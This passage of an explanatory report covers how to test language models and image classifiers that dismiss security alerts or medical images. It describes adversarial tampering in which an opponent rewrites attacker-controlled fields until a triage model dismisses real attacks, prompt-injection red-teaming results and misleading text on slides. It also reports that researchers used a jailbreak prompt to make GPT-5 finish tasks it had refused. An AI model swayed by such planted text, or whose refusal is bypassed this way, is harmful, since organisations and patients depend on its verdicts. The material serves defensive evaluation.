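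New attack types also exposed a problem with training. Canale first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,208 labelled alerts and then continued with reinforcement learning, which scored each of its verdicts. The model earned 1 point for dismissing a benign alert and nothing for sending it to a person. It lost 1 point for dismissing an attack and earned half a point for sending it to a person.

Suppose the probability that an alert is an attack is *p*. Dismissing it then earns (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average, and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Dismissal has the higher score whenever

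1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 0.4

The scoring therefore rewarded the model for dismissing alerts with a 39% chance of being an attack. If a review costs $30 and a missed attack costs $1 million, the cost rule allows dismissing an alert only when that chance is at most 0.003%, more than 13,000 times lower.

Reinforcement learning seemed to help when the training alerts included every attack type in the test. The share of attack alerts the model wrongly dismissed fell from 27% to 16%. Canale then left the ten later attack types out of the training and tested on 83 alerts from them. The model wrongly dismissed 36% of these before reinforcement learning and, across six runs, between 43% and 86% after it. A team that tested only on familiar attacks could have released the model because of the first result. Another round of the original training on labelled alerts, with no reinforcement learning,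 brought the share down to 13%.

Canale suggests that the scoring is a likely explanation, but the experiments can't confirm it. Making the penalty for dismissing an attack five times larger gave mixed results, with 43% of attacks wrongly dismissed in one run and 70% in another. One reason is that the training method compares verdicts within small groups and rescales their scores. If a group contains only dismissals and referrals to a person, a dismissal gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty was 1 point or 5. Few groups changed the model, so each run depends on a small amount of data.

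### Why other tests look better

Models did much better on SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. Its 135 alerts included 55 real attacks. GPT-5 missed three of them and raised no false alarms, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed one and escalated seven benign alerts. GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the four models, missed eight.

The task was easier than ALERT-BENCH's because the agent had to analyse a file of network traffic but never had to work out where in the company to look. The researchers cut recordings of traffic into pieces of about 10,000 packets, ran standard detection rules on them, and gave the agent each alert with the piece it came from. About a third of the misses in ALERT-BENCH followed searches that found nothing, which could hardly happen here. Many of the recorded attacks were also of noisy kinds, such as password guessing and floods of traffic, which probably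 left plenty of evidence in the file.

GPT-5 also rejected some of the material in the wider benchmark as a breach of its usage policy, so the researchers used a known jailbreak prompt to make it finish. A company is unlikely to use a jailbreak in its own triage, and should have a person review any alert that the model refuses to judge.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, left more of the investigation to the model but restricted how it could search. In the first call, the model picks from a short list of prepared database searches and may add one of its own, which the software checks for safety. In the second, it summarises the results, and in the third it gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round. The researchers ran each of four small models 100 times on half an hour of logs from an attack on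 a web server and 100 times on half an hour of logs with no attack.

On the attack, the models answered "malicious" in 81% to 100% of runs (93% on average) and "benign" in at most 4%. If uncertain cases go to a person, only the "benign" answers are misses. Letting models answer "uncertain" keeps the miss rate low, but it can also eliminate the savings in analysts' work. GPT-5-mini caught the attack in every run but answered "uncertain" in every run on the harmless logs, so analysts would still have had to review all of them.

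All 400 attack runs used the same attack and the same invented alert, which read only "Suspicious behaviour", so the result shows how consistently the models recognised one burst of failed logins and can't be used to estimate a miss rate for attacks in general. Without the workflow, none of the models ever answered "malicious", but they were also given only the alert and a summary of network traffic, never the failed logins. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of structure from the benefit of more evidence, although Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the difference almost entirely to the structure around the model.

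| Test | Share of alerts that were real | How the model got its evidence | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common designs | 18% | Searched the logs | 40–70% of attack alerts |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | 18% | Searched the logs, with more required before dismissal | 3% of attack alerts |
| Canale, no fixed rule | 57% | Received up to 25 events | 31–44% of detected attacks |
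| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 41% | Received the relevant traffic | 2–15% of attack alerts |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | One attack, repeated | Chose from prepared searches | 0–4% of attack runs |

The difficulty of the cases is a more likely explanation for this spread than the base rate. The models judged each alert separately, so a higher proportion of attacks in the test doesn't in itself make any one attack easier to catch. Canale's alerts had the highest share of real cases, but the models still missed far more than in SIABench, even though they received the evidence in both tests. Canale's attacks left small traces in several systems, and the simulation included harmless activity that looked like them.

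The workload depends on the base rate of attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet escalated 7 of the 80 benign alerts in SIABench. If 0.1% of alerts were attacks, the same error rate would produce about 87 false alarms for every attack.

### Reading an accuracy claim

A vendor's claim of "98% accuracy" can't be interpreted without the share of real cases in the test. Write *a* for the accuracy and *b* for the base rate. Even if every error was a missed attack, the share of wrong verdicts is only 1 − *a*, so

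highest possible miss rate = (1 − *a*) / *b*

Half of the alerts in the balanced part of SIABench were real, and GPT-5 was 98% accurate. Its miss rate was 4%, the highest possible at that accuracy and share of real alerts. If 18% of alerts were real, as in ALERT-BENCH, the same accuracy would allow a miss rate of up to 11%. If only 0.1% were real, the model could miss every attack and still be 98% accurate. At that base rate, accuracy would have to exceed 99.997% to guarantee a miss rate below the 2.7% ceiling from the cost rule.

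A model that misses more attacks can also have higher accuracy. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, had eight language models classify 178 alerts from a laboratory network, 104 of them real. GPT-4.1 was 70% accurate and missed 31 attacks, while GPT-4o was 67% accurate and missed 6. GPT-4o scored lower because it also flagged over 70% of the benign alerts. A buyer would need to compare both missed attacks and benign alerts removed to see this tradeoff.

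The source of the labels matters just as much, because a model can agree with past decisions without investigating anything. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, examined GUIDE, a public dataset of about 707,000 anonymised security incidents from 5,340 organisations. Looking up how an organisation had previously graded alerts from the same detector matched the label 91% of the time. Several large organisations gave every incident the same grade. A vendor could therefore report 91% agreement on such data with a product that only repeats each organisation's past grades.

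Liu and Wang looked for better public data and found that two other well-known collections also did not test whether a model can investigate an alert. In one, more than half of the training questions named the alert the agent was meant to find. In the other, a rule classified 44 of 46 alerts correctly by checking whether a task or service belonged to a Windows component. A model may therefore be able to score well on public benchmarks just by reading an alert's title.

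It helps to compare language models with much simpler systems on the same alerts. In the tests by Rieger and colleagues, a linear support vector machine, a decades-old classifier that costs almost nothing to run, struck the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. It had the advantage of training on other alerts from the same laboratory, but a security team with labelled records could also train one on its own alerts.

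Liu and Wang ran a similar check on their own system, in which ordinary software chooses an agent's searches and decides when to stop. On simulated alerts, the software alone reached a correct and properly supported verdict in 91.7% of cases. Four of the five language models they added scored the same when the software could choose the searches and end the investigation. If a product's accuracy comes mostly from fixed rules, a newer language model may not improve it much.

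An accuracy figure also applies only to the model version that was tested. GPT-4.5 Preview reached 82% accuracy in the tests by Rieger and colleagues, with far fewer false alarms than GPT-4o and almost as few misses, but OpenAI withdrew it shortly after the experiment. Vendors can replace the model in a product without changing the product's name, so a buyer should check whether it still runs the model that produced the advertised figure.

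## Testing against attackers who want their alerts dismissed

In security and content moderation, the person behind an alert writes part of what the model reads, and can keep changing it until the model dismisses the alert. The tests on recorded alerts don't cover this, because the attackers in them did nothing to influence the model that would judge their alerts.

An average miss rate is a poor measure of how a model will perform against such an opponent. Suppose 20 types of attack are equally common, and a model misses 40% of one type and none of the others. Its average miss rate is 2%, which would satisfy the example claim about reported emails. But an attacker who finds the weak type and uses only that will get past the model 40% of the time.

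*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres and have used language models. The interviewers' list of risks did not include attacks on the model itself, but participants kept bringing them up. Participants also said that as they delegate more to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks.

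Attackers can also make more attempts than before. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The tools are cheap, fast and quick to adjust after a failure. They exploit no new weaknesses and are noisy enough to detect easily, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier. The agency did not report attacks on triage models, but tests of those models should include a cheap program that keeps retrying.

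### Orders and plausible content

Text in an alert can tell the model what to decide, or it can make an attack look like ordinary business. Canale found plausible content far more effective than orders against triage. Adding orders to the simulated attacks made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dismiss one extra attack and Gemini 4 none. The comparison is slightly unfair to the orders, because Canale fixed them in advance, while the program that wrote the plausible content could revise it after each verdict.

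Instructing a model to ignore any commands in an alert does not protect against a false explanation, which contains no command and looks like the evidence the model needs to weigh.

Language models may also check reassuring claims less carefully than alarming ones. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. When a note wrongly stated that a safety check was present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than when they had true notes about the same operations. When a note wrongly stated that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, and it often rose because the model looked for the check and found it. Seven other models showed the same asymmetry on average.

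An attacker who wants an alert dismissed will supply reassuring claims, the kind these models checked least. The problem could be worse in triage. Liu and Gao's models could have checked every note against the code they were given, but the evidence that contradicts a false explanation in an alert may be in a system the triage model never searched.

### Text on slides and skin images

Pathology laboratories rarely face anyone who wants a cancer overlooked, but their images often carry text. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, in *A pen mark is all you need*, surveyed five German pathology institutions and found pen marks on 18% of slides. Two thirds of the marked slides, or roughly one slide in eight overall, had readable words or numbers, such as a count of lymph nodes containing cancer.

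The researchers gave slides to three general-purpose models from 2024 that can read both images and text, and asked questions such as how far a tumour had advanced. Without a handwritten label, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 64% depending on the task. A wrong label lowered it to 0% for all three models, and a correct one raised it to between 84% and 100%. A model tested on archived slides that pathologists marked after making the diagnosis may therefore score well just by reading their notes.

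These were general-purpose systems. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, from EKFZ for Digital Health, which co-led the study, suggests that models trained on pathology slides are probably less easily misled. An image classifier doesn't interpret words, but it could still learn to associate pen marks with cancer.

Newer general-purpose models have the same weakness. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 magnified skin images, half of them melanomas. Attaching one wrong word to each image cut accuracy from about 60% to below 2%. The models' stated confidence barely changed, so a confidence threshold would have given little protection. The researchers always chose the word that contradicted the true diagnosis, so this result is a worst case and not an estimate of how often such errors happen in practice.

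### Running the test

To start the test, the team lists every field that outsiders can write or influence. It then marks which facts come from records that outsiders can't change.

| Setting | Outsiders can write | Usually from trusted records |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Email text, file names, stated reasons for a request | Login times on the company's own servers, lists of staff and devices |
| Moderation | The post, its images, the user's profile | Account age, earlier decisions about the account |
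| Pathology | Referral notes, marks made before the slide arrived | Patient identity, scanner settings |

Which evidence the team can trust depends on the attack. For example, an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to alter the staff list, so the team should not count that list as independent evidence when testing attacks that use administrator accounts.

Next, the team takes real cases and lets an opponent, either a person or another language model, edit only the fields that outsiders control. The opponent sees the verdict after each try and can change the text again, up to a limit the team sets beforehand. Canale ran a test like this on attacks in which the attacker controlled some of the text, allowing up to eight tries against Flash-Lite and four against Gemini 4.

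| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Dismissed with no tampering | 19 | 4 |
| Added by the first try | 6 | 4 |
| Added by all tries | 15 | 4 |
| Total dismissed | 34 (74%) | 8 (29%) |

(The counts for the tries follow from Canale's percentages.)

The opponent's success after one try doesn't reliably predict its success after several. It beat Flash-Lite on 22% of the remaining attacks at the first try. If each further try had an independent 22% chance, the opponent would have succeeded on about 86% of those attacks within eight tries, but it succeeded on 56%. Against Gemini 4, later tries produced no further successes.

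The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of attack, in which text in emails or files makes an agent carry out a harmful task. Across five such tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always include at least one success, so some cases probably resisted every attempt. A team should therefore make as many attempts as a real attacker could and report the success rate after each one.

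The number of tries a test should allow the attacker depends on the setting. Canale's opponent saw every verdict, and its failures had no consequences. In a live network, an attacker seldom learns the verdict, and each failed try puts an alert in front of an analyst, unless the attacker can practise on the same model elsewhere. A moderation test should allow more tries, because social media users can usually see whether a post stays up and try again from a new account.

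### Reporting the added miss rate

The effect of the attacker is the difference between two miss rates on the same cases:

added miss rate = (misses with tampering − misses without tampering) / real cases

For Flash-Lite this is (34 − 19) / 46, or 33 percentage points, and for Gemini 4 it is (8 − 4) / 28, or 14 points. Because the cases are the same, differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. The opponent must leave evidence of the attack in place, or the test will count attacks that the opponent has removed.

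The added miss rate is misleading without the original miss rate, because a model that already misses most cases can miss only a few more. In the tests by Güler and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of 26 melanomas on the untouched images and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 10. With the wrong word attached, both missed all 26. The added miss rate was therefore 15 percentage points for Gemini and 62 for Claude, although neither model resisted the tampering.

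The team should also run the untouched cases several times, as in any test of a language model. When Canale rescored one attack without tampering, Gemini 4 dismissed it, though it had previously escalated it. Counting that dismissal as a success for the attacker would have overstated the miss rate added by tampering.

Teams need to repeat the test, with new attacks as well as old ones, whenever the model, its instructions or the fields it reads change. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some tasks and measured them on others, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. These figures don't apply to current models, but a team that reran only its saved attacks after an update could similarly overestimate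 how well the new version resists attack.

### What the defences achieved

Warnings in the model's instructions did little in any of these studies. Canale instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted, but the opponent still succeeded. Clusmann and colleagues told models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels, but accuracy with misleading labels stayed below 7%. Liu and Gao's best instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, seemed to recover 18 points on their first set of code but did not help on new code.

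Checking each claim separately worked better. Liu and Gao had the model check each note against the code in a separate call, then showed it which notes were false before it gave a verdict. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. But in a preliminary test on 30 pairs, having the model work through the notes as a checklist reduced the number of pairs it judged correctly from 11 to five or six, because it called more code safe after finishing the list.

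In triage, the equivalent is to check each reassuring statement against records that the attacker can't write to. Ordinary software can do much of this. For example, if the sender of an email claims to be a supplier, it can look up whether the company has ever paid that supplier. When Canale removed the tables that linked people, devices and services, the share of simulated attacks that reached analysts through Flash-Lite fell from 30% to 21%, with the same number of false alarms. Trusted records therefore help the model, but nobody was tampering with the alerts in that experiment.

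Fixed rules that reserve some alerts for people have the clearest advantage, because an attacker's text can't change the model's verdict on alerts it doesn't judge. Canale's limits on what the model could close cut the opponent's success rate from 56% to 30% against Flash-Lite and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4, though the second drop amounts to only about two attacks. But part of Canale's rule depended on the model's stated confidence, which a convincing explanation might well raise.

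Canale's complete system, which also sent the highest-risk alerts directly to analysts, did better. The opponent targeted seven attacks with up to four tries each and hid none of them. In two cases Gemini 4 dismissed the alert the opponent was working on, but another alert from the same attack, in which the opponent couldn't write anything, still reached a person. The evidence is weak because zero failures in seven attacks is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 35%, and because the opponent was a small model with a limited budget.

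None of these studies tested random human review, but some of its value can be calculated. If people review a random 1% of dismissed alerts, an attacker has a 99% chance of escaping review with one dismissed alert, but only a 37% chance with 100. Random review is therefore much stronger against a persistent attacker than against a single careful attempt, and nothing the attacker writes can change the odds. The selection has to be unpredictable, because an attacker could easily avoid a review that always covers the first alerts of the day. Reviewers also need to check the trusted records, or the explanation that persuaded the model may persuade them too.

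### No test covers every attacker

Testers can set an upper limit on the miss rate from recorded alerts by treating them as a sample of the alerts that will arrive. They can't do this for attacks, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything attackers might try. If an attacker fails in eight tries during a test, testers have learned only that this attacker didn't find a way through with that budget.

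CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, which suggests that a successful attack usually exists. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant, so an organisation can't assume that upgrading its model will make triage safer.

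Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were also likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A team that collects its test attacks against a small, cheap model may therefore find that they fail against the stronger model it plans to deploy, and wrongly conclude that the stronger model is safe. The team should let its test attackers practise on the model it will deploy.

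## Running the model alongside human readers in pathology and medical screening

Tests on recorded or staged alerts can't show how a model will handle later cases, which may come from new equipment and a different mix of patients, so the next step is to run it on live cases. Medicine has the longest experience of this, beginning with cervical smears in the 1990s. All the systems in this section are image classifiers, except the language models at the end. Their miss rates can't be used to estimate a language model's, but a language model can go through the same kinds of test.

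### Shadow running, staged release and randomised trials

In shadow running, the model gives a verdict on every live alert, and software stores the verdicts where the people reviewing the alerts can't see them. Those people decide every alert as before, so the model's mistakes harm nobody. Afterwards the team counts the real cases that people found among the alerts the model would have dismissed.

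A shadow run also shows how many items the model cannot process. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, an automated smear reader could not scan 977 of 9,665 samples, and 12 of those 977 were abnormal. The study excluded all 977, but a laboratory would need people to read them.

Running the model alongside human readers cannot detect real cases that both dismissed, unless someone rereads a sample of those dismissals. It also cannot show how readers will behave once the model's dismissals take effect and they face a shorter queue with a higher proportion of disease. High agreement in a shadow run can also hide missed disease. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the software called normal. Disagreement on even 0.5% would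 mean 500 women in every 100,000 cleared, and the agreement figure doesn't show how many of them had disease.

Staged release lets the model dismiss a small, low-risk share of alerts first and expands that share only if the results stay good. The first stage is usually the safest, because a good classifier gives very few real cases its lowest scores. In the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues scored, dismissing the lowest 10% of exams would have missed 3 of the 864 cancers, dismissing 21% would have missed 17, and dismissing 29% would have missed 31. A good result at one stage is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe. Staged release also has no control group, so a fall in the number of cancers found might come from the model or from a change in who attends screening.

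A randomised trial solves that problem by assigning patients by chance to the new arrangement or the usual one. It is the only one of the three designs that fairly measures the effect of leaving cases unread, including any change in how people read the rest. But it has to be very large. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women and the trial has to rule out a 10% fall, each group needs about 205,000 women for an 80% chance of passing, even if dismissal makes no difference. A shadow run could rule out a 10% loss with about 5,000 exams containing 29 cancers, if the model missed none of them, because it compares two verdicts on the same exam. However, it would rule out only the loss of cancers that the human readers had found.

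A sensible order is a shadow run to reject bad models with little effort, then a small first stage, and then a trial if the service is large enough to provide enough cases.

### How AutoPap won permission to clear slides

AutoPap was a machine made by the American company NeoPath to read Pap smears, which are samples of cervical cells that laboratory staff examine for signs of cancer. It scored the cells in each field of view and combined the scores into one number that ranked the slide by how likely it was to be abnormal (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009, *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*).

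The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved the machine as a quality-control system (FDA, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, 1995). It chose which slides to reread after a person had judged them normal, whereas laboratories otherwise reread a random 10%. Because a person had already read every slide, a mistake by the machine could not leave a woman's slide unread.

NeoPath then applied to use AutoPap as the first reader, which would clear some slides without human review. In September 1996, an FDA advisory panel recommended against approval and called for more prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary review, The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported.

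FDA had already said in its *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994) that a study of old slides would count only as a feasibility study. For the real test, the agency preferred consecutive patients and asked for three to five sites, each with enough confirmed cases to be analysed separately. Readers should not know the machine's result or each other's, and the company should test the final production model, not a prototype. The agency also ranked the ways of establishing the true diagnosis, with the patient's later health first, a biopsy second and a closer examination of the cervix third. A panel of people rereading the slide was acceptable only as a substitute.

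If a device found an abnormality on a slide that a person had called normal, the company had to tell the laboratory and make sure somebody followed up the patient. Any shadow run needs a similar rule, because it will sometimes reveal an abnormality that the human reader missed and that can still be treated.

NeoPath returned in August 1997 with prospective data on about 31,500 slides, according to a later notice in The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* column. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* gives the study's size as more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, so some slides may have dropped out of the analysis. On 28 January 1998 the panel voted 8 to 0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

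AutoPap was reportedly more accurate overall than current practice, with fewer missed abnormalities and fewer false alarms. This result compares the whole screening process with and without AutoPap. With AutoPap, people still read at least 75% of the slides and knew how the machine had ranked them, which may have helped them find more disease in those slides. Such a gain could hide missed cases among the slides that nobody read, so an evaluator should also ask how many real cases were among the dismissed slides.

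The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. The approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), sets these limits:

- The machine could clear up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully.
- It had to pick out at least 15% of processed slides for a second manual review.
- Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated as high risk.
- It could read only conventionally prepared smears.

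The 15% rule may not have covered the slides that the machine dismissed. The word "second" in "second manual review" suggests that a person had already read the slides once, and Pantanowitz and colleagues describe the review as rereading slides that had qualified as negative. But The Dark Report (1998), a trade newsletter, said that the rereading would cover 15% of both the slides the machine had cleared and the others. If the review covered only slides that a person had already read, the best-known safeguard in the approval never tested the machine's riskiest decisions.

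NeoPath's chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report that the company had deliberately requested a smaller share than it thought the machine could handle. He said it could demonstrate superior accuracy at 25% and expected to win approval for higher shares as the software improved. In 2001 the FDA extended the approval to slides made by a newer method, in which staff first suspend the cells in liquid. But according to Pantanowitz and colleagues, the limit was still 25% in 2009, eleven years after the first approval.

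### What the machine cleared in Manchester

AutoPap changed owners and became the BD FocalPoint. The best evidence on its dismissals comes from a British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011). *MAVARIC* randomly assigned cervical samples from nearly 73,000 women in Greater Manchester to manual reading alone or to both manual and machine-assisted reading. When a sample was read both ways, the worse result decided the woman's care, so no woman's care depended on the machine alone. For the slides that FocalPoint marked "no further review", the trial was in effect a large shadow run.

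The machine would have cleared 4,569 of the 20,882 slides (22%). Doctors found cancer, or precancerous changes serious enough to treat, in 321 of the women in this group. Ten of the 321 (3.1%) had slides that the machine would have cleared, and one of those ten had an early invasive cancer.

The researchers had added slides from clinics that investigate abnormal smears, to increase the number of real cases. The machine would have missed eight of the 99 cases outside routine screening (8%), compared with two of the 222 routine cases (0.9%). Because of this difference, which a single miss rate for the whole test would have hidden, the FDA's ban on high-risk slides looks well judged.

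Two misses in 222 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 2.8%. The true rate could be slightly higher, because disease on a cleared slide could be found only by the manual reading, while disease on any other slide had two chances of being found. The researchers also couldn't locate 2,522 of the machine-read slides in storage. Still, the miss rate looks small next to that of manual reading, which missed at least 24 of 445 cases, or 5%, across the routine samples in the paired group.

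FocalPoint also sorted the slides it did not clear by risk into five equal groups, so the trial shows what would have happened if a laboratory had let it clear more.

| Routine slides cleared | Share of all routine slides | Cases missed, out of 222 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No further review" only | 22% | 2 | 0.9% |
| Also the lowest-risk fifth of the rest | 39% | 11 | 5.0% |
| Also the next fifth | 55% | 23 | 10.4% |

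Moving from the first row to the second would save less than twice as much work but cause more than five times as many misses. This is probably why raising a limit because the first stage went well is risky.

Laboratory staff looked quickly at the slides marked "no further review" and identified none of the four women with the most serious disease. Reviewers who spend a few seconds on a dismissed alert may likewise add very little protection.

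A system can dismiss alerts safely and still make the overall service worse. Kitchener and colleagues judged the clearing function very reliable and worth considering as a way to save staff time. But they advised against the wider system, in which the machine also shows a screener the most suspicious-looking fields of the remaining slides. Machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, a bigger drop than the limit they had set in advance. In 46 of the 61 missed cases they re-examined, the machine had displayed the abnormal cells and the person had misread them.

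They also estimated that clearing slides based on the machine's result alone would save about £2,500 for each extra case missed, counting all slides and not only the routine ones. A health service that values finding such a case at more than £2,500 should keep having people read the slides. The cost rule for security alerts works the same way, except that here the trial measured the misses used in the calculation.

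FocalPoint stayed in use for many years. In 2018 its maker corrected the temperature range on its label because the machine might fail to start in a cold room. FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (2018) lists 1,063 units across eight countries, but that total includes the workstations where people read slides, so it doesn't show how many laboratories let the machine clear any slides. The fault was safe because staff would have read the slides by hand. The FDA was still handling a change of parts supplier in July 2022, according to *P950009 S026* (2022). Hologic's Genius, a newer system for cervical slides, has a more modest role. The FDA's review describes an algorithm that helps people examine digital images of the slides.

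### PRAIM, where people still read every mammogram

PRAIM, a much larger study of mammograms in the German screening programme, did not test automated dismissal, though it often comes up in arguments for it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every exam, with or without help from Vara MG, an image classifier. Researchers from Vara, which makes the classifier, co-wrote the paper.

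The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal because it rated them highly unsuspicious. If a radiologist judged an exam clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, a safety-net alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

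Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with software support and 5.7 without it, and recalled women for further tests at about the same rate. These figures are statistically adjusted because each radiologist chose, exam by exam, whether to use the software. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. A check that replaced the software with a placebo found almost no difference between the groups, which supports the adjustment, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary. Most of the additional cancers were tumours that had not yet become invasive, some of which would probably never have caused harm.

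None of this measures the effect of leaving exams unread, but the study includes a shadow run, in which the software also scored the control group's exams without showing the radiologists its results.

| | Software hidden | Software visible to at least one radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Exams tagged normal | 107,164 | 154,891 |
| Cancers found among them | 25 | 20 |
| Cancers per 10,000 exams tagged normal | 2.3 | 1.3 |
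| Share of all cancers found in the group | 2.1% | 1.2% |

The left column is the better estimate of what the software would miss. When radiologists could see the "normal" tag, they found only a little over half as many cancers per tagged exam as when they could not. They may have looked less carefully at those exams, since they spent an average of 39 seconds on them and 67 seconds on others. But the two groups of exams may also have differed, and with only 45 cancers the gap could be partly due to chance. A team that runs a model in shadow should still hide its verdicts from the human readers, or it may undercount the misses.

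Even 2.1% is incomplete, because it leaves out interval cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. The group with software support would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6% when people read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group. Almost all of the benefit in cancers found comes from the safety net, which a clinic can use without dismissing any exams, so these results are weaker support for dismissal than they appear.

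The recalls allow a fairer comparison. Across both groups, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose exams the software had tagged normal, and 45 of them had cancer. Dismissing those exams would have spared about 67 healthy women a recall for each cancer missed. By the European estimate that Fan and colleagues derived, finding one cancer is worth about 111 avoided false recalls, so dismissing the exams would be a poor trade on recalls alone. It could still be worthwhile for the time saved, since the exams tagged normal took up nearly half of the reading time measured in the supported group. That judgement depends on how scarce radiologists are, so the increase in detection can't settle it.

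### Replaying dismissal on eye photographs

Many recent studies only simulate dismissal, using old images that doctors have already read. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Some coauthors were on the staff of VUNO, which made the classifier.

Three retina specialists labelled each photograph for three diseases. The researchers scored each specialist against the other two and left out photographs on which those two disagreed. Dismissing every photograph that the classifier marked negative cut the reading for diabetic eye disease by about 92%, but average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. Sensitivity fell from 85.7% to 84.5% for age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, and did not change for blocked retinal veins.

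These averages include the specialists' disagreements, which makes the classifier's failures hard to see. A specialist scores a correct detection only when the other two also saw the disease, so the study's totals measure the classifier's performance on photographs that all three considered diseased.

| Disease | Photographs all three specialists called diseased | Dismissed by the classifier | Miss rate |
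|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 417 | 15 | 3.6% |
| Macular degeneration | 552 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Blocked retinal veins | 305 | 0 | 0% |

VUNO's software used a cut-off for each disease, set beforehand on separate data, that was meant to catch 99% of cases. On the clearest cases of diabetic eye disease, the software missed more than three times as many cases as intended. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, although some patients contributed several photographs, which makes this less certain. A cut-off that met its target on one set of images therefore needs a shadow run at each new hospital before anyone relies on it.

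The simulation also covered only three diseases. A specialist who opens a photograph to look for diabetic damage may notice signs of glaucoma, which the study did not include. If software dismisses the photograph, no specialist has the chance to notice them. Likewise, when a model correctly closes a security alert, no analyst has the chance to notice a different attack in the surrounding records.

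### A pooled figure for chest X-rays

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies of classifiers that separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones without a radiologist. The pooled sensitivity was 97.8%, and the review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use.

That conclusion is hard to accept from these data. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated five as having a high risk of bias. The sensitivity of individual studies ranged from 66.7% to 99.9%. A hospital installs one system and not the average of eleven, so the pooled figure says little about what it should expect. Three studies supplied 98% of the X-rays, and their results were very different:

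| Setting | X-rays | Sorted without a radiologist | Abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian healthcare system | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) |
| Preventive screening in Russia | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) |

The Russian study, apparently also led by the review's first author, has the best result, but its denominator is puzzling. It implies that 45% of people in a general screening programme had abnormal X-rays and that the classifier raised no false alarms. The review puts the usual share of abnormal X-rays between 1% and 20%. The calculation may have counted every X-ray the software did not clear as a correctly detected abnormality. The 290 misses would give a miss rate of 0.5% if 10% of the X-rays were really abnormal, and 5% if 1% were. Most of the other counts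 are also reconstructions, because only two of the studies published the full table of right and wrong verdicts.

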